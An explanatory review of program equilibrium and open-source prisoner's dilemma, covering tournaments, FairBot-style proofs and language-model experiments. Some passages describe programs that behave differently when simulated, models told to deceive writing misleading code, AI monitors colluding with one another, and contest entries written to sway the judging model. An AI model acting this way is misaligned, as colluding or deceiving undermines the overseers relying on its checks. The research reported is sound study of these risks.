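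Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, agree that helpers soon die out in an ordinary evolutionary tournament, but they built one in which teams survive. They placed 40,000 programs on a square grid, where each played only its eight neighbours, and the highest scorer in each neighbourhood took over the site in the middle. The team's programs all started as leaders, and in each generation each leader had a 70% chance of permanently becoming a helper. Starting from 20% of the grid, the team displaced each of six rival strategies, including tit for tat and always defect, within 200 generations.

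This is close to Shalizi's second case. When a leader wins, its copies inherit its tendency to turn into helpers, so new helpers keep appearing even though the existing ones do badly. About 60% of the team had to be helpers for the team to keep up with tit for tat.

The Southampton programs didn't need to evolve, because the same people owned all of them and wanted one to win. The low scores of the others didn't matter to the owners. Shalizi is right about independent players who each care about their own score, but many programs can belong to one person or company, as copies of a single AI model in a market might. Similarly, Li and colleagues think sacrifice makes economic sense only if the leader's win is worth enough to make up for the helpers' losses.

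### A coalition of separate owners

In 2020, a group of entrants who each wanted to win tried to form a team in a contest organised by the LessWrong user lsusr. The rules, set out in *The Darwin Game* (2020), encouraged different people to coordinate but banned one person from coordinating several entries. On each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added to 5 or less, each program scored its own number, and otherwise neither scored. This is closer to bargaining than to a prisoner's dilemma, and two cooperative programs would usually take turns playing 3 while the other played 2. The contest was an evolutionary tournament, and programs could read their opponents' source code.

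An earlier game of this kind, played by a university class, had shown that when rivals share a recognition code, a program can give the code without keeping the rest of the agreement. A coalition of students agreed that their programs would open with 2, 0, 2, cooperate with any program that did the same, and play 3 against everyone else. Three members' programs gave the signal but cooperated with outsiders as well. These programs quickly pulled ahead, and the loyal ones died out.

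The 2020 coalition tried to solve this by checking code instead of moves. A user called Vanilla_cabs wrote a template, CloneBot, that cooperated fully with an opponent only if a shared section of their source code was identical. The clones would work together until round 90, by which time the members hoped to have eliminated everyone else. After that, each member's own code would take over. Ten people agreed to join, and eight of them submitted clones that kept to the agreement.

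Another entrant, Multicore, joined to betray the rest and spent more than eight hours looking for a way past the check. To compare two programs, the check split their code into lines with a Python function that treats an obscure character as a line break, though Python doesn't treat it as one when running a program. Multicore used this character to turn part of the shared code into one long comment. The check still found the required lines, but Python skipped them and ran Multicore's own code.

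Multicore's program could now cooperate with the clones, as well as with outsiders that the clones were trying to eliminate. Multicore also recruited two people who had no time to write a proper entry, and persuaded them to submit programs that gave way to any opponent that played the right opening moves. This was Southampton's method on a small scale, and the rules allowed it because the programs came from different people.

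Bugs in the game's code spoiled the first two runs. In the third, Multicore's program won, and none of the loyal clones lasted until round 90. Before the result was known, one member of the coalition said it should have made everyone fit their own code on a single line. That might have stopped Multicore, but the member thought it might also have annoyed many of the others into leaving.

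## How could programs that read each other's code cooperate in a single round?

The clones in the 2020 Darwin Game read their opponents' code to decide whom to help over a long match. But programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate in equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a single round.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then outputs a move. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software agents that act for people online, and started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

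In the ordinary game, your move can't affect the other player's, but in the open-source game the other program can respond to your code. If you switch to a program that defects, the other program may defect as well, leaving you with 1 point instead of 3.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares two files:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
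    otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit this program, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1 point, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named the program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and pointed out its weakness, which is that two programs written from the same idea will defect against each other if their code differs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even an added comment is enough to cause this. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but only ones they already know about.

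### Looking for a proof

It would be better to check what the opponent will do than how its author wrote it. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and see. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever moves. Barasz and colleagues used a search for a mathematical proof instead:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with me: cooperate
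    otherwise: defect
```

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

It is much harder to see what two copies of FairBot do when they play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked a version of this question. Around 95% expected the programs to find no proof and defect.

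Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft that these programs cooperate. The proof uses a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove, for some statement P, that P is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove P itself. This condition is demanding, because a system that met it for every statement could prove every statement, including the false ones.

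Let P be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The code shows that P meets the condition, since if a proof of P exists, FairBot cooperates. P is therefore provable, and both copies cooperate. For this case, the reasoning behind Löb's theorem goes roughly as follows:

1. Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to construct the sentence "If this sentence is provable, the two programs cooperate", and call it Ψ.
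2. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together these give a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. That is the proof the programs are looking for, so they cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate. But that is Ψ itself, so we have just proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch and colleagues also describe CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which sounds friendlier because it cooperates by default. But two copies of CupodBot defect, by the same argument with the moves swapped.

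FairBot can't run exactly as written, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch and colleagues therefore use DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which checks only proofs of up to k characters. A version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length shows that two copies of DupocBot still cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small, a program can fail even against a simple opponent. For example, a CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") that can check only ten characters can't prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

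FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could get 5 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself.

### Simulating the opponent

There is also a way to make simulation stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent:

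```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent's program against me and copy its move
```

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. Every program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty. Each run has probability ε of cooperating outright, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average, which is 3 if ε is 1/3 and 100 if ε is 1%.

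If ε is too large, the opponent can take advantage of the unconditional cooperation. Let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. The opponent receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave differently in the two. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q, and with the usual payoffs the opponent's expected score is

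3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

An opponent that always cooperates (q = 1) gets 3 points, while one that always defects (q = 0) gets 1 + 4ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2. But an opponent that randomises can sometimes beat both. At ε = 0.4, cooperating five times out of six earns about 3.02 points, while always defecting earns 2.6.

To rule this out, we can start with an opponent that cooperates except with a small probability d. When its real move is a defection, it gains 2 points. The simulated move is drawn separately, so with probability (1 − ε)d, ε-grounded FairBot sees a defection in the simulation and copies it, which costs the opponent 3 points. The small deviation doesn't pay if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, so ε can be at most 1/3. Larger deviations don't pay either, because the opponent's expected score, plotted against its probability of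 cooperating, q = 1 − d, is a curve that bends downwards. If the curve is not falling as q reaches 1, the score is highest there.

This matches the condition for tit for tat in repeated play, that w be at least 2/3, with 1 − ε in place of w. Oesterheld points out that both strategies begin by cooperating and then copy the opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the chain of simulations as a repeated game of random length. The real move corresponds to the last round, but neither program can tell that it is the last.

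With three or more players, the simulations can multiply forever. A program that simulates two others starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every outcome that comparing source code can.

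### What the theory leaves open

These designs let independent players cooperate in a single round without a contract or any chance of meeting again. But they depend on each program running the code its opponent reads, and Multicore's trick in the Darwin Game shows that reading code correctly isn't easy.

The theory also doesn't single out one program to submit, because many pairs of programs are in equilibrium, including two that always defect. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for open-source games, which implies that equilibrium programs in the prisoner's dilemma can produce any pair of average scores that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each gets at least 1 point. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates with probability 7/11, and each would defect if the other player submitted anything else. The first would average 1.91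 points and the second 3.73, the same split that Press and Dyson's extortioner obtained from an unconditional cooperator.

Proof search can be very slow because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the two programs are similar, which is also when a flexible method is least useful. In 2022 they left open whether DupocBot could finish on an ordinary computer. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its move. Simulation avoids that problem if the program can run the network.

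People might also choose different designs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that several of these designs can still cooperate with each other. FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot do so because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if its simulation shows FairBot cooperating. A proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would in turn make the proved statement true, so Löb's theorem applies as before. PrudentBot's second test has to be relaxed, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with always defect. If the test requires only a high probability of defection there instead of certainty, PrudentBot cooperates as well. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

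### Outcomes checked by computer

It can be hard to work out what two programs will do, even when both are only a few lines long. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues published outcomes they had verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean.

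Critch and colleagues expected that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, so it seems that they should make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues couldn't prove this outcome, because swapping the two moves in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the moves turns any proof into another of the same length. In that system the expected outcome holds for every search limit. DupocBot scores 5 and CupodBot scores 0, because CupodBot gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt.

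They also found a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' exercises. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had marked it as easy to see that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but DIMCID defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect, and the statement would then be true because its condition, that DIMCID cooperates, would be false. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

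Duclaux and colleagues considered 12 programs, which form 78 pairs if each also meets its own copy. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. In these nine, a program searches for a proof of a statement that is true only because some other search fails, so it has to prove that failure within its own search limit. Proving that no proof of up to k characters exists may itself take more than k characters.

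### How much do programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues then used eight of the programs in an evolutionary simulation, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When programs could fully read each other's code, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside always cooperate and a one-round relative of tit for tat.

In practice, a program may have only partial information about its opponent. In a second set of simulations, each program received a list giving the probability that its opponent was each of the eight programs. It cooperated if the programs it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, so a higher α means more caution. Transparency ranged from 0, where the list gave no information about the opponent, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly. The table shows the transparency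 needed for full cooperation when programs that behave alike were the hardest to tell apart.

| Caution (α) | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

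The exact thresholds probably don't mean much outside this field of eight programs. They also depend on an assumption about two of the undecided pairs, both involving DupocBot. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold, and 959 of the 1,000 populations cooperated at full transparency instead of all of them.

A theorem in the same work gives a more general reason to expect transparency to matter. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, then any equilibrium in which they don't choose programs at random ends in mutual defection. This could happen if an opponent can only test a program on a fixed set of inputs, because the program's author can make it cooperate on those inputs and defect on all others. Duclaux and colleagues care about this because some safety methods rely on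 AI agents to check one another. Mutual cooperation between those agents would be collusion, so a designer might want them to know less about each other.

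## What happened when people and language models wrote such programs?

By 2013 there were several designs for programs that could cooperate in a single round by reading each other's code, but apparently nobody had held a contest to see what people would submit. That summer AlexMennen, a member of LessWrong, organised one.

### Twenty-one programs, one round each

Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme. It took its opponent's code as input and had ten seconds to return C or D. AlexMennen received 21 entries, and each played one round against every other entry. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the entry with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

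If a program crashed or ran out of time, it got the points for cooperating, and its opponent got the points for facing a defector. AlexMennen chose this rule so that nobody could gain by failing to move or by making an opponent fail.

The three highest-scoring programs ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. A participant then ran the contest another 100 times, and the order changed:

| Submitted by | What the program did | Official score | Average in reruns |
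|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponents, but always ended up defecting | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Stalled, then defected against nearly everyone | 33 | 37.08 |

If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40, one point more than the winner. The average official score was 29.4, slightly less than halfway between the scores for universal defection (20) and universal cooperation (40).

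Luck mattered a great deal in the official run because each pair met only once. Three people submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. In the reruns, their averages were within 0.1 of each other, and the two coin-tossing programs dropped to sixth and seventh.

Sy's program still came third in the reruns, so luck alone doesn't explain its result. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a program's score by 1 point and raises its opponent's by 2. A program that cooperates at random with probability q averages 3 − q against always cooperate and 1 − q against always defect. Against a program that simulates it once and copies the result, it averages 1 + q, because that opponent sees cooperation, and so cooperates, with probability q. Sy's program had q = 0.2, which gives averages of 2.8, 0.8 and 1.2. It scored almost as much against unconditional cooperators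 as a pure defector would, and simulators still cooperated with it a fifth of the time.

Quinn's program, the best in the reruns, cooperated with always cooperate and defected against every other program. Quinn hoped this would fool programs that tested their opponents against always cooperate. Before defecting, the program waited for nine of its ten seconds, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. That opponent then got 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection, while Quinn's program got 1 either way. Lowering an opponent's score helped Quinn only because the prize depended on rank.

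The program earned its points by defecting. Its average of 37.08 points implies that, in a typical rerun, about seven of the 17 programs it defected against cooperated with it.

### Why the code readers did badly

Many entrants had planned to write a version of a program they called MimicBot, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the move the simulation produces. MimicBot is essentially the ε-grounded FairBot that Caspar Oesterheld analysed five years later.

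selbram's program was a MimicBot with an extra test. Programs received the opponent's code but not their own, so a program that wanted to simulate a match had to contain a way of reproducing its own code. selbram checked whether opponents did this properly, in order to defect against any that weren't really simulating. selbram had expected many more MimicBots and plenty of mutual cooperation. In the official run the program never once cooperated, and this served it well.

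nshepperd started from PrudentBot and replaced its proofs with simulations. nshepperd removed the part that exploits unconditional cooperators, fearing that other programs would punish it, and then three people entered always cooperate. The program also had a bug that made it crash whenever it simulated an opponent that ran simulations in the usual way. It scored 25.

Other entries were even weaker. One entrant noticed during testing that their program cooperated with a program that always defects and defected against a copy of itself, but submitted it anyway. Another participant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with one that always defects. The theorists' designs all avoid at least this mistake.

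At least seven of the 21 programs ignored the opponent's code. One commenter said that the people who worked hardest had prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs. Several people blamed the programming language, which few of them knew well. One had built a test tournament in Python, where a program that always cooperated did well against the strategies people were discussing. This person entered that program partly because the more complex ones were too hard to rewrite in Scheme.

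The contest provides little evidence about how well carefully written programs that read their opponents' code would do against one another, because hardly any took part. It does show that a program can be safe against exploitation and still lose, because when many entrants are exploitable, the programs that exploit them score the most points.

### A hundred rounds with simulation

In 2014 another LessWrong member, tetronian2, ran a contest that avoided some of these problems. Programs could no longer read the opponent's code, but they could run it on a history of play they chose. Entrants who didn't know Haskell, the contest's language, could send a description for the organiser to turn into code. Matches lasted exactly 100 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

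Eleven programs played a round-robin. The lower-scoring half was eliminated and the survivors played again, until one was left or all the remaining programs were tied. The organiser ran this tournament 1,000 times.

In 963 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the last stage and tied, having cooperated with one another in every round. Each used simulation to find out whether its opponent would punish a defection, then cooperated if it would and defected otherwise. Five more runs ended in a tie between CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot.

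Everyone knew which round was the last, which in LessWrong's 2011 contest had led the best programs to defect in the last two rounds. Simulation lets a program punish such a defection before it happens. CheeseBot's author gave a simple example:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then. If it would defect in either round, or the simulation takes too long, defect now.
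3. Otherwise, cooperate.

Suppose an opponent has cooperated for 97 rounds. Three more rounds of cooperation would earn it 9 points. If it defects in round 98, it gets 5 points and then at most 1 in each of the last two rounds, or 7 in total. If it is set to defect later, the program defects first, and the opponent gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds. Steady cooperation is therefore the best reply, and two copies of the program are in equilibrium even though the last round is known. The simulations eventually stop because the program runs none in rounds 99 and 100.

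The actual entries weren't quite this watertight. A program called TatForTit defected against CheeseBot in round 98 and against DavidMonRoBot in round 99. In 32 runs it met those two in the third stage, with these scores:

| | Against CheeseBot | Against DavidMonRoBot | Against TatForTit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TatForTit | 298 | 300 | – | 598 |
| DavidMonRoBot | 300 | – | 295 | 595 |
| CheeseBot | – | 300 | 293 | 593 |

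Because programs could be eliminated, giving up points to hurt a rival was worthwhile. TatForTit would have scored 600 by cooperating throughout, but it defected against CheeseBot. This lowered its own score by 2 points and CheeseBot's by 7, which was enough to knock CheeseBot out. TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot by 300 to 295 and won the run.

TatForTit won so rarely because it was usually eliminated in the first stage. It and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot started defecting against each other at the beginning of their match and continued almost throughout, so each scored about 100 points when it could have had 300. Losing those points was generally enough to eliminate TatForTit but not VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot.

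It isn't clear how much the simulations helped. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well, since few opponents were naive enough to exploit. SimHatingTitForTat, which ran no simulations and defected against any opponent that departed from tit for tat, had the second-highest average score in the first stage. The most elaborate entry, Pip, had almost 500 lines of code for sorting opponents into types. It was eliminated in the first stage of every run, and when the organiser later played it against a copy of itself, both always defected.

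### Programs of 240 characters

A later contest combined visible code with repeated play. In *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, entrants wrote JavaScript programs of up to 240 characters. Each program could read and run its opponent's code. Matches had a random length of 1 to 100 rounds, and the payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0.

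Of the 62 submissions, 20 never competed properly. The organiser, Isaac King, excluded eight before the start, mostly because they altered variables outside their own code. Twelve more failed during the tournament, eight because of syntax errors.

The winner was Multicore, who had also won the 2020 Darwin Game. Multicore's program simulated the opponent's current move and its next two moves if the program defected twice. If the simulated moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", the opponent was cooperative but would retaliate, so the program played tit for tat. Otherwise, it defected. Some opponents had been written to detect the contest's official simulation function and behave differently inside it, so Multicore wrote a separate one within the 240-character limit.

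Scores were adjusted for match length, so a field of pure cooperators would have earned 84 points each. Multicore's program scored 85 and was the only one to beat that figure. Tit for tat came tenth with 66, always defect scored 57, and always cooperate came last with 42. The average score was 59.5, or about 1.42 points a round, close to the 1.47 in the 2013 contest. In both contests, the programs got a little less than half of the gain from full cooperation.

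Betting gave participants a new reason to collude. A participant called roma realized that the easiest way to make money was to pick a strong program, enter others that would help it, and then bet on it. All three of roma's programs helped Multicore's, though the two participants had not arranged this. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without such help.

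For a planned sequel, Manifold asked participants not to form secret agreements and ran each program in isolation. Isolation made simulation much slower, and Multicore regularly ran out of time even on simple opponents when it used the new simulation function.

### Proofs and shortcuts

Like the programs of Barasz and colleagues, the successful entries checked what an opponent would do, but they ran the opponent instead of searching for a proof. A simulation is easier to write than a proof search, and it works on opponents whose authors never thought about proofs. However, it shows only what the opponent does in one test. A random program may move differently the next time, and a program that detects the test can cheat.

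Some entrants used much cruder ways of reading code. In an unofficial rerun of the Darwin Game, where programs chose numbers from 0 to 5, an entry called RaterBot estimated how aggressive an opponent was by counting the 2s and 3s in its code, according to *The Darwin Game*. Exploiting mistakes in other people's software worked better. *The Darwin Game* reports that MeasureBot and Multicore's entry, the two programs that exploited previously unknown flaws, took an early lead in that rerun. In the official run, Multicore's program overtook MeasureBot between rounds 21 and 40.

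The theory mostly leaves such problems out. Duclaux and colleagues, for example, consider only sets of programs that are all certain to finish and return a move. That is reasonable for proving theorems, but a third of the Manifold entries failed or broke the rules, and Quinn's program, by design, made its opponents run out of time.

Contest entrants also face a different problem from the one in the theory. Program equilibrium is about the best reply to one particular opponent, whereas an entrant has to do well on average against all the other programs without knowing what they are. The contest results don't contradict the theorems, but they show that people who are free to submit any program seldom arrive at one of the cooperative equilibria on their own, at least on the first attempt and with a prize for coming first.

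### Language models as readers and authors

Writing a program that analyses other programs is hard for a person to do in a weekend. Language models can read code directly and write a new program after seeing how the last one performed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

Their reading test, SPARC, uses 239 strategies from the Python library that Vincent Knight and colleagues used to rerun Axelrod's tournament. A model sees a strategy's code and has to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names so that models couldn't just recognise names such as "TitForTat". In the hardest version they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the accuracy of some of the twelve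 models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Scrambling the names made only a modest difference, so the models were mostly following the logic of the code. Reasoning made a bigger difference. Without it, Mistral Small predicted 40.2% of the original programs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict, as they had been for the simulators of 2013.

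These are good scores for models that are now well behind the best, but the question is easy because it has only two possible answers and the opponent always cooperates. SPARC doesn't test whether a model can predict how another program will respond to the model's own program, which may itself depend on a prediction about the other one. A model would need to do that to play an open-source game well.

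In the second experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. A contest had ten stages. In each stage, both models wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds, with access to each other's code. Before writing the next program, each model saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers gave the models one of three goals:

- score as many points as possible
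- score as many points as possible without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- score as many points as possible, using deception where it helps.

They ran every pairing ten times in each of two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, each of which has one player's colour. Players earn one point when they collect a coin of their own colour and lose two when their opponent takes one. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

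The instructions affected the programs the models wrote. According to GPT-4o's judgments, which the researchers used to assess the programs, models with the cooperative goal mostly wrote defences against whatever the opponent had done before. Models told to use deception tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead a reader, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. Every type of model scored best against the cooperative type, which the other two moderately exploited.

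The researchers also tracked how much each program used its opponent's code while running. This use was highest in the first stage and then fell sharply. The models were still responding to their opponents, since the judge classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had written before. But they did so by rewriting their own programs between stages, so the programs no longer needed to read the opponent's code while running.

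Because the models wrote a new program at each stage, the experiment was more like an ordinary repeated game than the single-round games of the theory. A model that writes an exploitative program in one stage can expect a response in the next. That expectation may have contributed as much to the cooperation as the visible code did, and the experiment had no comparison in which the code was hidden.

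The programs also became simpler with each stage of the prisoner's dilemma, as the models dropped their code-reading sections and settled on variants of tit for tat. But in the Coin Game they grew more complex for most of the contest. One model with the deceptive goal wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each, and chose the move with the best result.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores in an evolutionary model that started with equal shares of the three types. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximised their points took over from every starting mixture. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative models and one with only deceptive models. The researchers suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, whereas a program for the Coin Game also has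 to handle space and timing. They acknowledge that the programs may also have been influenced by how common tit for tat is in the texts that models learn from.

They describe the stable outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but that label is too strong, since each type faced only two alternatives, all written by one model. In an earlier study they cite, Hutter trained programs by trial and error to play with full knowledge of each other, and those programs did not settle into cooperation.

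### Strategies in plain language

In the Open Strategy Dictator Game, which another LessWrong member announced in 2025, entrants describe their strategies in a few paragraphs of prose instead of code. In each match, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with the other, the recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both descriptions and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. The organiser thought that contests between programs had proved unworkable because a program clever enough to analyse others is too complicated for them to analyse.

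In early matches, the dictator could divide 60 units in any proportion, and in later ones the dictator chose between sharing equally and taking everything. If players added up their units, two who always shared would do no better than two who always took, since each would average 30 over the two roles. Under the announced rules, a player's score was therefore the logarithm of their share, which makes two equal shares worth more than one large share and one of nothing. This restores the dilemma, because both players do better if both share, but a dictator still gains by taking everything.

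Entrants used the format to write conditions that would be very hard to program. "Universalizability" shares if a population made up entirely of the recipient's strategy would mostly share. "Chivalry" treats recipients as they would treat someone who always shares. "Intelligence" shares only with strategies that actually depend on who the recipient is. It therefore took all 60 units from "friend-to-all", which shares with everyone, while Chivalry split the money with friend-to-all.

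A language model can apply such rules to strategies in any wording, whereas CliqueBot needs identical code. But the model has to use judgement where a proof would settle the question. A strategy called "hard-line" gives nothing to anyone who wouldn't split equally with it or who is generous to selfish players. To apply it, the model has to decide how the recipient would treat hard-line, which may depend on how hard-line would treat the recipient. Löb's theorem resolves this kind of circularity for FairBot, but here the outcome depends on where the model stops reasoning.

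An entry's text can also sway the model that reads it. One commenter expected the best entry to be a text that made any model reading it act in the author's favour, whatever the other strategy was. The organiser's answer was to read the entries and reject obvious attempts.

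## How do language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

Most tests of language models use the ordinary repeated game, in which players see each other's moves but not each other's code. Some researchers show the model the history of the match and ask for its next move each round. Others ask it to write a complete strategy in advance, as Axelrod's entrants did, and have a computer play it.

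### One move at a time

The earliest results come from models now several generations old. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 played the same game differently depending on the story used to present it, and cooperated most when the story was about friends sharing. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, these three models cooperated at least as much as people typically do, but GPT-4 was much less forgiving and never again cooperated with an opponent that had defected once.

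Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven evolutionary tournaments. Six shared a basic design, starting with two copies each of ten classical programs (including tit for tat, grim and win-stay lose-shift), one OpenAI model and one Google model. The 24 players met in a round-robin in each of five generations, with high scorers gaining copies from one generation to the next. Before each move, the model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short explanation and chose a move. The models made 31,949 of these decisions across the seven tournaments.

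The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often they cooperated and where they ranked by score among the twelve kinds of player.

| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Google's place | OpenAI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63% | 81% | 8th | 7th |
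| Older | 25% | 47% | 80% | 9th | 7th |
| Newer | 10% | 85% | 88% | 7th | 6th |
| Newer | 25% | 77% | 87% | 4th | 8th |
| Newer | 75% | 2% | 96% | 4th | 7th |
| Newer, with a random program added back each generation | 10% | 84% | 87% | 7th | 8th |

Tit for tat can be in equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. A 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round meets that condition, but a 75% chance falls far short. At 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, in line with the theory, and grew from two copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had died out by the third generation.

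The seventh tournament put these two models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku against a random program and a Bayesian program, which guesses an opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. All three models cooperated more than 90% of the time overall, but in the round after being exploited, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Each player started with four copies. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so differences this small could easily be luck.

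### What does it take to do well?

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models highly competitive, mainly because they nearly always survived. But surviving was not very hard. A strategy's number of copies in the next generation depended on the square of its score relative to the average, and was rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or about 13% below to lose one. In the newer models' tournament with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as a sign that medium-length matches produce a stable balance, but rounding alone would have the same effect whenever scores are fairly close.

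Gemini's one big win also depended heavily on which programs were entered. None of the ten classical programs always defected, and one that did would have played almost exactly as Gemini did, because matches lasted only 1.3 rounds on average. The result shows that Gemini could tell when to defect, which GPT-4o mini could not, but a program that simple would probably have won just as easily.

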